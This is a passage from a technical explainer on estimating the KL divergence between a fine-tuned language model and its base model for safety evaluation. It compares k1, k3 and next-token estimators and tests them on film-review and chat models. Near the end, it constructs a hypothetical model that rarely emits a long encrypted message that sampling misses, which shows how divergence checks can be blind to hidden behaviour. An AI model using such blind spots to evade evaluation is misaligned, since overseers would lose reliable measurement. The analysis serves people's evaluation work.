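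The average of k2 is 32% too high here, but it can also be too low, so it isn't a reliable upper bound. For example, a quantilizer that keeps exactly the top half of its base distribution has a log-ratio of log 2 on every output it produces. Its divergence is therefore 0.693 nats, but its average k2 is 0.240, about a third of the true value.

The same trick works for the reverse divergence, KL(π₀‖π). Schulman derives the estimator r log r − (r − 1), which is also never negative and requires samples only from the successor. In the example, it averages 0.277 nats, the value calculated earlier.

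### Schulman's two tests

Schulman compared the formulas on bell curves, where the exact divergence is known. The successor was a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The base was the same curve with its mean moved to 0.1 in the first test and to 1 in the second. If the means are μ apart, the divergence is μ²/2, which gives 0.005 and 0.5 nats. His code draws ten million samples, enough to make the measured bias and spread nearly exact. He reported both as multiples of the true divergence:

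| | Bias, KL 0.005 | Standard deviation, KL 0.005 | Bias, KL 0.5 | Standard deviation, KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

When the true divergence is 0.005 nats, a single k1 value has a standard deviation 20 times the divergence. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the divergence takes 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. At 0.5 nats, it takes 400 samples with k1 and about 290 with k3, so most of k3's advantage is gone.

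The bias of k2 grows with the divergence. For two such bell curves, its relative bias is half the divergence in nats, which gives 0.25% in the first test and 25% in the second. These figures agree with Schulman's measurements.

Evaluators would most like to certify small divergences. As calculated earlier, the divergence must be below 0.082 nats to guarantee that an event with a one-in-a-million probability under the base stays below 1% under the successor. If the log-ratios are normally distributed and the true divergence is 0.08 nats, k1 needs 2,500 outputs to reach a standard error of 0.008, and k3 needs about 210.

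### How often k1 gives a negative estimate

In the Gaussian case, k1, the log-ratio of a sample x, is μ²/2 − μx. Since x has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, k1 is normally distributed with mean μ²/2 and standard deviation μ. A single sample gives a negative k1 48% of the time in Schulman's first test and 31% in his second.

Averaging reduces the standard error only in proportion to the square root of the number of samples. With 400 samples at a divergence of 0.005 nats, the standard error is 0.1/√400, or 0.005, the same size as the divergence. The estimate is then negative whenever it falls more than one standard error below its mean, which happens about 16% of the time. The probability of a negative estimate depends only on the number of samples times the divergence. That product must reach about 11 to reduce the probability to 1%, which takes roughly 2,200 samples at 0.005 nats but only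 22 at 0.5.

A correct calculation can produce a negative estimate, and removing negative estimates biases the average upward. Suppose many evaluators each use 400 samples to estimate a true KL divergence of 0.005 nats. Their results will average 8% too high if they replace negative estimates with zero, and 29% too high if they discard them. Keeping negative values is better when the estimates will be pooled, for example across prompts.

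### Larger divergences

Schulman's tests stop at 0.5 nats, but his Gaussian example has exact formulas for any divergence. The figures that follow are calculations from those formulas and not results he reported. The inverse ratio is r = exp(μx − μ²/2), whose variance is exp(μ²) − 1. Its covariance with k1 is −μ². Adding the pieces gives

variance of k1 = μ²

variance of k3 = exp(μ²) − 1 − μ²

For two Gaussians with unit variance and different means, the variance of k1 grows in proportion to the divergence, while the variance of k3 grows exponentially. The two variances are equal at a divergence of about 0.63 nats. Amini and colleagues measured an average divergence of 6.76 nats for a fine-tuned GPT-2 model. At that divergence, the Gaussian example gives standard deviations of 3.7 for k1 and about 860 for k3, so k3 would need about 55,000 times as many samples to match the precision of k1.

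The exponential comes from outputs that are likely under the base but rare under the successor. At 6.76 nats, about one output in 8,500 accounts for half of the average of r. The other outputs mostly have r close to 0, which makes k3 about equal to k1 − 1. A k3 estimate from a few hundred samples is therefore usually too low by most of a nat.

Adding r − 1 also doesn't help with outputs that the successor has made far more likely, which are usually the ones that worry a safety evaluator. For those outputs too, r is near 0, so k3 is about k1 − 1. If a few of them have enormous log-ratios, both estimators have the same problem.

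### The best coefficient

A coefficient of 1 is convenient but not necessarily the best. Schulman noted that one could solve for the λ with the lowest variance, but he left it there because the answer depends on both distributions and is hard to calculate. Amini and colleagues give the solution. The best λ is minus the covariance of k1 and r − 1, divided by the variance of r. They also prove that the covariance is minus the sum of the two KL divergences, so

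best λ = [KL(π‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π)] / variance of r.

The numerator contains the divergence that the evaluator is trying to estimate. When λ cannot be calculated, one suggestion is to estimate it from a separate pilot sample.

In the Gaussian case both divergences are μ²/2, and the formula becomes

best λ = μ² / (exp(μ²) − 1).

| KL (nats) | Standard deviation of k1 | Standard deviation of k3 | Best λ | Standard deviation with best λ |
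|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.0071 | 0.995 | 0.0071 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 0.63 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 0.075 | 1.9 |
| 6.76 | 3.7 | 860 | 0.00002 | 3.7 |

For very close models, the best coefficient λ is almost 1, and k3 is about as good as an estimator of this kind can be. When the KL divergence is 6.76 nats, the best λ is almost 0, and the evaluator may as well use k1. In between, a fitted coefficient does better than either. The variance is a parabola in λ with its minimum at the best λ, so k3 (λ = 1) has lower variance than k1 (λ = 0) only if the best λ is above one half. In the three-output example, k3 does better than k1 because the best λ is 1.19, and using that value would reduce the standard deviation from 0.265 to 0.227.

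The one drawback of fitting the coefficient λ is that individual values can be negative unless λ = 1. With λ = 0.58, they can be as low as −0.12. This drawback is minor, since being positive doesn't make an estimate accurate.

Schulman wrote that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator", and people have applied the remark more broadly than he did. He was comparing k3 with k2 at 0.5 nats, where k3 has a slightly smaller standard deviation and no bias. In the Gaussian case, k3 has the smaller standard deviation up to about 0.73 nats. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for a popular implementation of PPO, quotes the same words while offering k3 as an alternative to k1. The remark holds against k1 only up to 0.63 nats, and the 1,000-token text in the earlier example has a KL divergence of 10 nats.

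Amini and colleagues point out that k3 is not guaranteed to have a variance as low as k1's, and they found prompts on which its variance can be unbounded. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader formula for combining any two unbiased estimators, in which the best coefficient is also not generally 1.

### Scoring whole outputs or single tokens

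So far, r has been the ratio for a whole output. For a text, that is the product of the ratios r₁, r₂, … of its tokens. An evaluator can apply the formula once to this product, or apply it to each token's ratio and add the results.

For k1 the choice makes no difference, because log-ratios add up over tokens. For k3 the two versions are

whole output: (r₁ · r₂ · … · rₙ) − 1 − log r

sum over tokens: (r₁ − 1) + (r₂ − 1) + … + (rₙ − 1) − log r

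Both are unbiased estimates of the divergence between whole texts. For any fixed prefix, the next token's ratio, averaged over the successor's choices, equals the sum of the base's next-token probabilities, which is 1. Each bracket in the second version therefore averages to zero, as does the product minus 1 in the first.

The whole-output k3 and the sum of per-token k3 values can differ greatly on individual texts. If a text has 100 tokens, each 1.2 times as likely under the base as under the successor, the product of the ratios is about 83 million, and so is the whole-output k3. The sum over tokens is about 1.8. Both are valid estimates, but a single value as large as the first would dominate an average over thousands of texts.

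Under the Gaussian formulas, the error of k3 depends heavily on how the divergence is spread across positions. If 6.76 nats are spread evenly over 100 independent positions, each contributes 0.068 nats, well below the 0.63 above which k3 has a larger standard deviation than k1. Because the variances add, the sum of the per-position k3 estimates has a standard deviation of about 1, compared with 3.7 for k1 and 860 for k3 on whole outputs. If all 6.76 nats fall on one position, the standard deviation of the k3 sum is 860 again. The case for k3 therefore depends on the divergence being small at each position, which a small average doesn't guarantee.

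Fine-tuning can easily produce an exception. Suppose the base begins half of its answers with a certain phrase, and training reduces that to one answer in 10,000. The ratio for the first token of the phrase is then 5,000, and its k3 is about 4,990. If the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, the divergence at that position is 0.692 nats. In 9,999 answers out of 10,000, k1 gives 0.693, which is almost exact, and k3 gives 0.193.

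### When the successor drops outputs entirely

The average of r is 1 only if the successor can produce everything the base can, as Amini and colleagues mention in a footnote. Otherwise, the average of r is the base's probability of the outputs the successor can still produce, and the average of k3 is too low by the base's probability of the rest. This error is at most 1 nat when k3 is computed on whole outputs, and k1 doesn't have it.

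Quantilizers with f < 1 always drop outputs. The one with f = 0.4 from the earlier example has a divergence of 0.916 nats, and its log-ratio is 0.916 on both of the outputs it still produces. One sample scored with k1 therefore gives the exact divergence. Every sample scored with k3 gives 0.316, so taking more samples doesn't reduce the error.

When k3 is summed over tokens, the loss can recur at every position. Suppose a successor is identical to its base except that it cuts off the bottom 1% of the next-token probability at each step and scales up the rest. If the evaluator uses the log-probabilities after the cut, as the definition requires, every token has r = 0.99. Over 1,000 tokens the true divergence is 10.05 nats, and k1 gives exactly that. Summing k3 over tokens gives 0.05. Computing k3 once on the whole output gives 9.05, which is much closer in this case.

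An evaluator can partly check for this by averaging r over the sample. If the average is well below 1, the successor has either dropped part of the base's range or made it so rare that the sample missed it. The evaluator can't tell from the average which of these happened, but k3 is too low either way.

### What training libraries compute

Libraries for RL on language models generally estimate the KL divergence token by token. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes this as common practice and writes both k1 and k3 as sums over tokens. According to its history, early work on training from human feedback used k1. The 2024 paper that introduced GRPO, an RL algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, proposed k3. Shah and colleagues say that practitioners often prefer k3 for its lower variance. In the Gaussian calculation, k3 does have lower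 variance as long as the divergence at each token is small. Whether k3 is also a good penalty to train with depends on its gradient.

The libraries differ in their default estimators and in how they combine per-token values. Hugging Face's PPO implementation uses k1 by default and sums the values over each output. Its *GRPO Trainer* computes k3 for each token, averages over the tokens in each output, and then averages over outputs. PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate* returns one k3 value per token, which the user can then sum or average.

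Averaging within each output first can distort the total. Suppose half of a successor's outputs have 10 tokens and a summed divergence of 1 nat, and the other half have 1,000 tokens and 10 nats. The mean divergence per output is 5.5 nats. The GRPO formula averages within each output and then across outputs, which gives 0.055 nats per token. Multiplying that by the mean length of 505 tokens gives 27.8 nats, about five times the true value. Pooling all the tokens before averaging gives 0.0109 nats per token, and multiplying that by 505 gives the correct 5.5 nats.

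PyTorch's documentation warns that its k3 is unbiased only if the tokens are sampled from the distribution whose log-probabilities the user supplies as the sampling one. With tokens from anywhere else, the result is still never negative, but it estimates neither KL divergence. In the three-output example, scoring the base's outputs instead of the successor's gives an average k3 of 0.248, while the two divergences are 0.347 and 0.277. An evaluator who scores old transcripts, or outputs from an earlier version of the successor, would make this mistake with no obvious sign of it.

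Another library, verl, offers all three formulas per token but alters k3. It first limits the log-ratio to between −20 and 20 to prevent numerical overflow, then caps the k3 value at 10. The cap takes effect when a token is more than about 13.6 times as likely under the base as under the successor, or more than about 60,000 times as likely under the successor as under the base. According to verl's guide to its settings, *训练配置参数与指标说明*, the KL loss is off by default, and its default type is this capped k3, averaged over tokens.

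A cap keeps the variance finite and reasonably protects a training run, but it can only lower an estimate. For the phrase that training made rare, it replaces the occasional value of 4,990 with 10. As the sample grows, the estimate converges to 0.194 nats, while the true divergence at that token is 0.692 nats.

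## Does using the full next-token distributions make the estimate more accurate?

Using the full distributions usually makes the estimate more accurate, but this isn't guaranteed. The formulas k1, k2 and k3 use only the probabilities of the tokens that the successor picked. At each position, both models also compute a probability for every other token in the vocabulary, and Amini and colleagues proposed an estimator that uses these probabilities too.

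### How the next-token estimator works

The evaluator draws an output from the successor, as before. At each prefix of that output, from the empty one to the complete text, the evaluator computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions by summing over the whole vocabulary. The sum of these divergences is the estimate from that output, and the final estimate is the average over outputs. The estimate still depends on which prefixes are sampled, but the divergence at each prefix doesn't depend on which token the successor picked next.

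In the earlier example, every text opens with "yes" or "no". The base opens with "no" 10% of the time and the successor 50%, and they diverge by a further 2 nats after "no" and not at all after "yes". The first position contributes 0.51 nats whichever word is sampled, so the next-token estimate is 2.51 for a text that opens with "no" and 0.51 for one that opens with "yes". These average to the true divergence of 1.51, with a standard deviation of 1. If every continuation after "no" has a log-ratio of exactly 2, k1 gives 3.61 or −0.59, with a standard deviation of 2.1. The next-token estimator therefore requires less than a quarter as many samples for the same accuracy.

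By the chain rule, the sum of the next-token KL divergences, averaged over all the successor's texts, equals the full KL divergence. The estimator averages the same sum over a sample of those texts, so it is unbiased. It is never negative, because each term in the sum is a KL divergence. Unlike k3, it also stays correct when the successor drops some outputs. In the earlier example, where the successor cuts off the bottom 1% of the next-token probability, it gives the correct 10.05 nats.

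Amini and colleagues call their method Rao–Blackwellized, after the statisticians C. R. Rao and David Blackwell. Rao–Blackwellization replaces an estimator with its average given part of the data. This keeps the estimator's mean the same and never raises its variance. Amini and colleagues apply it separately to each token's log-ratio, given the tokens before it.

### What it costs

For a text of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the next-token estimator uses 100 million probabilities from each model, while k1 uses 1,000. The models have to compute almost all of these numbers anyway. The last layer of a network multiplies and adds thousands of numbers to score one token, and the KL sum adds only a few operations per token. Amini and colleagues conclude that the total running time grows at the same rate for both estimators.

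Memory can be a bigger problem. At four bytes per number, the full distributions for that one text take up 400 megabytes per model. An evaluator can process one position at a time and discard the distributions, but a training run has to keep more of them to compute gradients. In *Efficient KL Divergence Estimation via Truncated Top-K Integration for Large Language Models*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) call the memory needed in training prohibitive and propose summing over only the k most probable tokens. They report that the result closely tracks the exact next-token estimator.

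Summing over only the top few tokens suits training better than safety evaluation. If the successor gives a token a probability of one in 10,000 and the base gives it e⁻¹⁰⁰, the token adds about 0.009 nats to the divergence at that position, but the shortcut would leave it out. Over 1,000 such positions, the omissions would add up to about 9 nats.

The next-token estimator also requires more access than k1, because it uses both full distributions at every position, while k1 uses only the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens.

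### The film-review test

Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on a version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, that had been trained to write film reviews. They made a successor by training it further to write positive reviews. For each training prompt, they sampled four continuations and used a sentiment classifier to pick the more positive text in each of the six possible pairs. They then trained on these preferences with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the other.

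For the test, they took the first two to eight tokens of 512 other reviews as prompts and drew 4,000 continuations of each prompt from the successor. They computed each estimate from one, five or ten samples per prompt and repeated this until they had used all 4,000. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the estimates, in nats.

| Estimator | 1 sample | 5 samples | 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
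| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Horvitz–Thompson | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| k1 plus a fitted multiple of r − 1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Next-token | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The next-token estimator has the lowest standard deviation, 0.11 compared with 0.16 for k1, so it needs about half as many samples as k1 for the same precision. Its standard deviation was also consistently the lowest when Amini and colleagues looked at prompts individually.

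k3 does far worse than k1. Its standard deviation is 16 times as large, and its mean is 0.48 nats too low, which they attribute to numerical trouble with very large values of r. Fitting the coefficient of r − 1 on 1,000 samples removes the damage but gives no improvement over k1. This agrees with the Gaussian calculation, in which the best coefficient at 6.76 nats is almost zero.

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which comes from survey sampling, counts each distinct text once. It weights the text's log-ratio by the successor's probability of the text, divided by the chance that the text appears in the sample at all. With one sample, the two probabilities are equal, so the estimator equals k1. With more samples, it could differ from k1 only if texts often repeated, and long texts almost never do.

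### A counterexample to the guarantee

Amini and colleagues also stated a theorem that the next-token estimator's variance is never higher than k1's, and repeated it in the abstract of the conference version, *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*. In October 2026, Re and colleagues showed that the theorem is false. Two of them, Tim Vieira and Ryan Cotterell, had co-written the original paper.

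Their counterexample uses two-token texts. The base produces ax and bx a quarter of the time each and bz half the time. The successor produces only ax and bx, half the time each. Each is twice as likely under the successor as under the base, so k1 gives log 2, or 0.693 nats, for every sample. This is the exact divergence, and k1 has no variance.

For the next-token estimator, start with the first token. The successor picks a or b with probability ½ each, while the base picks a with probability ¼ and b with probability ¾. The divergence between these distributions is

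½ · log(½ / ¼) + ½ · log(½ / ¾) = ½ · log(4/3) = 0.144 nats.

After a, both models always generate x, so the second position adds nothing. After b, the successor always generates x but the base does so only a third of the time, which adds log 3, or 1.099 nats.

| Text | k1, token by token | k1 | Next-token, position by position | Next-token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ax | log 2 + 0 | 0.693 | ½ log(4/3) + 0 | 0.144 |
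| bx | log(2/3) + log 3 | 0.693 | ½ log(4/3) + log 3 | 1.242 |

The next-token estimates average to 0.693, so the estimator is unbiased here too. But its standard deviation is half of log 3, or 0.549 nats. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 120 samples, whereas k1 is exact after one.

The middle columns of the table show what went wrong. In the text bx, the first token has a negative log-ratio because the successor picks b less often than the base does. The second token has a log-ratio of log 3, and the two add up to log 2. The next-token estimator replaces the first log-ratio with an average over a and b, which is the same whichever token was sampled. It therefore keeps the log 3 that follows b but loses the negative term that partly offset it.

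### Why averaging each step can add noise

Each token's log-ratio equals its average over the possible next tokens, which is the exact divergence at that prefix, plus a deviation from that average. Adding up over the text gives

k1 = next-token estimate + total deviation,

and therefore

variance of k1 = variance of next-token estimate + variance of total deviation + 2 × their covariance.

The next-token estimator has the lower variance unless the covariance is negative and its magnitude exceeds half the variance of the total deviation. Re and colleagues prove this criterion in slightly different notation.

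The sign of the covariance depends on what follows the tokens whose probability the successor has changed. In the yes-or-no example, the successor made "no" more likely, and the text after "no" also diverges more. High deviations therefore go with high later divergence, so the covariance is positive and the next-token estimator does well. In the counterexample, the text after b diverges more even though the successor made b less likely. A model trained to write praise could behave this way if it seldom opens with a complaint but, when it does, has to diverge strongly from the base to recover.

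By the Rao–Blackwell theorem, averaging over the next token, given the prefix, cannot raise the variance of that token's contribution. The theorem does not guarantee the same for the sum of the contributions, because it requires the whole estimator to be averaged given the same information, and here each term is averaged given a different prefix. The variance of the sum also includes the covariances between terms, which averaging can increase or decrease.

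The published proof goes wrong here. It introduces a separate copy of the text for each position, treats the copies as independent, and near the end replaces them all with one text. The variances of independent copies add, but the log-ratios of tokens in a single text can offset each other. In the counterexample, each token's log-ratio has a variance of 0.30, so two independent copies would give a total variance of 0.60, but the variance for one text is zero.

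*Filtered Monte Carlo*, an earlier statistics paper, studies this problem for estimators that average each part conditional on a progressively longer history. It proves that this averaging reduces variance for one broad class of these estimators if certain parts are positively correlated.

The counterexample is also a quantilizer, which keeps ax and bx and drops bz. Its cut falls exactly between outputs, and for every such quantilizer, k1 is exact from one sample. The next-token estimator still varies from sample to sample whenever some prefixes are more informative than others about whether the base would go on to produce an acceptable text.

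k1 can also vary little when the successor was trained under a KL penalty. If training found the exact maximum of the reward minus β times the divergence, each output's log-ratio would be its reward divided by β, minus a constant. k1 would then hardly vary once nearly all outputs earned about the same reward. Real training only approximates this maximum, so the effect may be weaker.

### The film-review test repeated

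Re and colleagues reproduced the film-review test with a successor they had trained themselves by the same recipe. They again used 512 prompts and 4,000 samples for each. Their standard deviations look very different from those of 2025:

| Estimator | Mean | Standard deviation, 1 sample | Same, divided by √512 | 2025 value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.69 | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Horvitz–Thompson | 6.69 | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
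| k3 | 6.47 | 35.67 | 1.58 | 2.54 |
| k1 plus a fitted multiple of r − 1 | 6.36 | 11.44 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Next-token | 6.69 | 2.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| k1 and next-token, blended | 6.69 | 1.90 | 0.08 | – |

The two papers' figures probably differ because they measure the spread of different things. The 2025 table combines the prompts, so an estimate from "one sample" is an average over 512 outputs, one for each prompt. Averaging over 512 independent outputs divides the standard deviation by √512, or 22.6. The 2026 figures appear to be for a single output from a single prompt. Dividing them by 22.6 brings k1 and the next-token estimator close to their 2025 values.

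To estimate the divergence on one prompt with a standard error of 0.1 nats, an evaluator would need about 420 samples with the next-token estimator, 1,100 with k1 and 127,000 with k3. Reading the 2025 table as if it described one prompt would suggest that three samples are enough for k1. The 2025 figures also leave out the variation between prompts, because every repetition used the same 512 prompts. An evaluator who wants the average over all the prompts users might send has to add that variation.

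Adding a fitted multiple of r − 1 to k1 more than tripled the standard deviation in the reproduction. The best possible coefficient can't do worse than k1, since a coefficient of zero gives k1 itself, but a coefficient estimated from a limited sample can, particularly when r is occasionally enormous.

### Results on larger models

Re and colleagues then compared k1 and the next-token estimator on more pairs of models. One pair was Tülu-3, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, before and after DPO training. For Gemma-2, a 9-billion-parameter chat model, they used three successive rounds of further training on preferences. The figures below are for outputs of up to 256 tokens.

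| Successor and base | Variance of next-token estimator ÷ variance of k1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, after and before training for positive reviews | 0.86 |
| Tülu-3, after and before DPO | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2, further-trained and original | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2, consecutive rounds of training | 0.06 to 0.11 |

At a ratio of 0.86, the next-token estimator needs 14% fewer samples than k1 for the same accuracy. At a ratio of 0.06, k1 needs about 17 times as many samples as the next-token estimator. The gain is largest when the two models are close, whether we compare different pairs of models or different prompts. The reason is much the same as for k3. When the models are close, nearly all the scatter in k1 comes from terms that average to zero. Here those terms come from which tokens are sampled, and the next-token estimator removes them.

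Longer outputs seem to reduce the gain. The reproduction of the film-review test implies a ratio of 0.38 with 50-token outputs, compared with 0.86 for the same two models at 256 tokens. This is possibly because some texts diverge more than others at almost every position. These differences between texts grow in proportion to length, while the random deviations of single tokens partly cancel and grow only with the square root of length. Averaging over next tokens removes the single-token deviations but leaves the differences between texts.

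The next-token estimator had lower variance than k1 for each of these pairs of models as a whole, but k1 had the lower variance on 63 of the 4,096 individual prompts (1.5%). Apparently all 63 came from Tülu-3, because k1 had the lower variance on 12.3% of that model's 512 prompts, which is also 63. The 1.5% figure is weak evidence about other successors, because five of the eight test configurations compared versions of Gemma-2 that were close to each other.

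These counts are uncertain because Re and colleagues drew only 100 samples per prompt for the chat models. A variance estimated from 100 samples is typically off by about 14%, even when the data are normally distributed. The median ratio on the 63 losing prompts was 1.134, or about 13% above 1, which is close to that error. Some of the losses may therefore be due to chance, and some real losses may have been missed. The theorem is still false, because the counterexample doesn't depend on sampling.

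### Blending the two estimators

k1 and the next-token estimator are both unbiased, so any fixed blend of them is unbiased too. Re and colleagues write it as

blend = k1 − α · (k1 − next-token estimate).

Setting α = 0 gives k1 and α = 1 gives the next-token estimator. The difference in brackets is the total deviation from before. It averages to zero, which makes it a control variate, like r − 1 in k3. The variance is lowest at

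best α = covariance of k1 and the total deviation ÷ variance of the total deviation.

At this value the blend can't have a higher variance than either estimator alone. In the counterexample k1 is constant, so the covariance and the best α are both zero. In the yes-or-no example the best α is 1.91, and the blend gives exactly 1.51 for both openings. A blend with α other than 1 can be negative, as can k3 with a fitted coefficient.

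In practice the evaluator has to estimate α from samples. Using the same outputs to fit α and to compute the KL estimate can bias that estimate. Re and colleagues avoid this by splitting the sample into parts and using, for each part, an α fitted on the others.

In the reproduction, the fitted blend lowered the standard deviation from 2.05 to 1.90. On the 63 prompts where the next-token estimator had a higher variance than k1, fitting lowered the median variance ratio from 1.134 to 0.974 and brought the ratio below 1 for about two thirds of them. Over all prompts, the share with a lower variance than k1 rose from 98.5% to 99.5%. It did not reach 100% because a fitted coefficient only approximates the best one. For entropy instead of KL divergence, fitting gave slightly worse results on the ten prompts where the simple version already had the higher variance.

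### Potentials

The blend is part of a more general method. Re and colleagues define a potential as any function that assigns each prefix a number, which serves as a guess at the text's final value. The final value is then the starting guess plus the changes in the guess. Their estimator replaces each change with its average over the possible next tokens. It is unbiased for any potential that meets a mild technical condition, but its variance depends on how accurate the guesses are.

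The ideal potential is the expected final value given the prefix. It accounts for everything that can happen next, so its average change is always zero and the estimate never varies. The evaluator can't use it directly, because its value at the empty prefix is the divergence they want to estimate. The next-token estimator uses a cruder potential, the log-ratio of the prefix, which ignores the rest of the text. In the counterexample, the ideal potential is log 2 after either first token. The cruder potential is log 2 after a but log(2/3) after b, because it leaves out the log 3 still to come.

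A potential that predicts the remaining divergence could therefore do better. Re and colleagues trained potentials to estimate how often a small story-writing model produces texts at each level of readability, but not to estimate KL divergence. The potentials, learned from samples, reduced the variance of an existing estimator by a median of 10% to 13%.

The method can also directly measure how often a model writes a given phrase. At each position in a sampled text, the evaluator computes the probability that the phrase starts there, whether or not it actually does, and adds up these probabilities. Re and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 with 7,647 phrases of one to six words. For half of the 3,700 phrases where they could measure the gain well enough, the method needed no more than about 1.3% of the computation that plain counting needs for the same precision. Phrases of seven or more tokens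 never appeared in four million plain samples, but the method gave an estimate for each of them from 4,000 samples.

For an evaluator worried about one particular string, such as a known password or a forbidden command, this is far more informative than the event bound. But most harmful behaviour can take many wordings, and a list of phrases won't cover them all.

### Rare tokens and rare continuations

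Using the full distributions helps with a rare token if the sample reaches the prefix before it. Suppose the token that has probability one in 10,000 under the successor and e⁻¹⁰⁰ under the base can appear only at the start of a text. A thousand samples scored with k1 would have a 90% chance of missing it. If it appeared once, it would raise the estimate by 0.09 nats, ten times its true contribution. The next-token estimator includes the correct 0.009 nats in every sample.

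However, the next-token estimator can still miss divergence in the text after that token. If the successor diverges from the base by a further 1,000 nats after picking the token, this adds 0.1 nats to the true divergence. The estimator includes those nats only when the sampled text contains the token, so it misses them as often as k1 does.

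## How do rare outputs distort the estimate?

A sample that misses rare outputs usually gives too low an estimate, because the missing outputs can add any amount to the true divergence but can subtract very little from it. This happens because the log-ratio L has two very different tails. The lower tail consists of outputs that the successor produces less often than the base, and the upper tail consists of those it produces more often.

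### The two tails of the log-ratio

Take all outputs whose log-ratio is below −t. The successor gives each of them less than e⁻ᵗ times the probability that the base gives it. Added up, the successor's probability of the whole set is at most e⁻ᵗ times the base's, and the base's is at most 1. So

probability under the successor that L < −t ≤ e⁻ᵗ.

Whatever the two models are, a log-ratio below −10 turns up at most once in 22,000 of the successor's outputs.

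These outputs can't lower the average much either. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) prove in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that the negative log-ratios together subtract at most 1 nat. A slightly longer argument gives a tighter bound. If the outputs with negative log-ratios have total probability a under the successor, they subtract at most a · log(1/a), which is never more than 1/e, or 0.37 nats. If a is 0.001, they subtract at most 0.007 nats.

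The upper tail has no such limit. The base can give a long enough text almost any probability, however small, and the successor can still write that text once in a thousand outputs. If we knew that the divergence was at most 1 nat, we could conclude that L exceeds 1,000 in at most 0.14% of outputs, but the divergence is what the evaluator is trying to estimate.

### A behaviour that a thousand samples can miss

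Suppose that once in a thousand outputs the successor writes a particular text to which the base gives a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A string of 87 random tokens would be about that unlikely if the base considered all 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary equally probable at each step, so the text could be a long encrypted message. In everything else the successor copies the base, which makes every other output 0.999 times as likely as before. The divergence is

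0.001 · (1000 + log 0.001) + 0.999 · log 0.999 = 0.993 − 0.001 = 0.992 nats.

An evaluator now draws 1,000 outputs and averages their log-ratios, which is the k1 estimate.

| Times the text appears | Probability | k1 estimate | Standard error computed from the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | −0.001 | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 18% | 1.99 | 1.40 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 2.98 or more | 1.72 or more |

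The estimator is unbiased, because samples in which a rare output appears two or more times make up for those in which it never appears. But an evaluator has only one sample. If it contains no rare output, every sampled log-ratio is the same, so the standard error is zero even though the estimate is badly wrong. Adding 1.645 standard errors, the textbook rule for an upper bound, then leaves the estimate unchanged.

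The evaluator also can't tell from a sample without the text how improbable the text is under the base. The true divergence would be 0.012 nats if the base gave the text a probability of e⁻²⁰, and 1,000 nats if it gave the text a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. In all three cases the evaluator would see the same 1,000 outputs with the same log-ratios. Switching to k2 or k3 makes the estimate positive, but it is only 0.0000005 nats.

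A true divergence can't be negative, so an estimate of −0.001 with no scatter means that 0.1% of the successor's probability has moved to outputs the sample missed. With real successors, the log-ratios of ordinary outputs vary, which hides such a small negative value. If their standard deviation were 0.89 nats, as in the three-output example, reducing the standard error to 0.001 would take about 800,000 outputs, and the text would have appeared about 800 times by then.

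The same problem affects training methods that check probability ratios on sampled actions. PPO, for example, discourages updates that push a sampled action's ratio outside a fixed interval around 1. *Ordered Policy Optimization* (Cho and Xu, 2026) cites earlier work showing that all the sampled ratios can lie inside the interval while the KL divergence is arbitrarily large or infinite. In the example above, every ratio in a sample without the text is within 0.1% of 1.

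### What the next-token estimator adds

The next-token estimator always includes the divergence at a rare opening token, but it misses what follows unless the successor picks that token. Suppose the base gives the opening token a probability of e⁻²⁰, and the tokens after it account for the remaining factor of e⁻⁹⁸⁰. The exact divergence at the first position is then

0.001 · (20 + log 0.001) + 0.999 · log 0.999 = 0.012 nats.

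The other 0.98 nats come from later positions in the text. So 37% of samples give an estimate of 0.012 nats, again with a standard error of zero, though the true divergence is about 80 times as large.

Even this small signal depends on the text having an unusual beginning. If the text's improbability is spread evenly over 100 tokens, with a factor of e⁻¹⁰ each, the first position contributes only 0.002 nats. An evaluator could see from the full distributions which token has become more likely and then search deliberately for rare events, but averaging over samples doesn't include that search.

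### Outputs the successor has almost abandoned

k3 misses the hidden text just as k1 does. Its other weakness is the lower tail, where outputs are common under the base and rare under the successor. k1 can afford to miss those. An output with a log-ratio of −t contributes only −t to k1, and such outputs are so rare that the total stays small. But it contributes about eᵗ to k3, which can cancel out the rarity completely.

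Suppose the quantilizer with f = 0.4 produced output A, which has a base probability of 60%, once in 100,000 outputs instead of never. The divergence would still be 0.916 nats. In 99% of samples of 1,000 outputs, A never appears, so k1 gives 0.916 nats and k3 gives 0.316. In the other 1%, A appears once, with an r of 60,000, and k3 gives about 60 nats.

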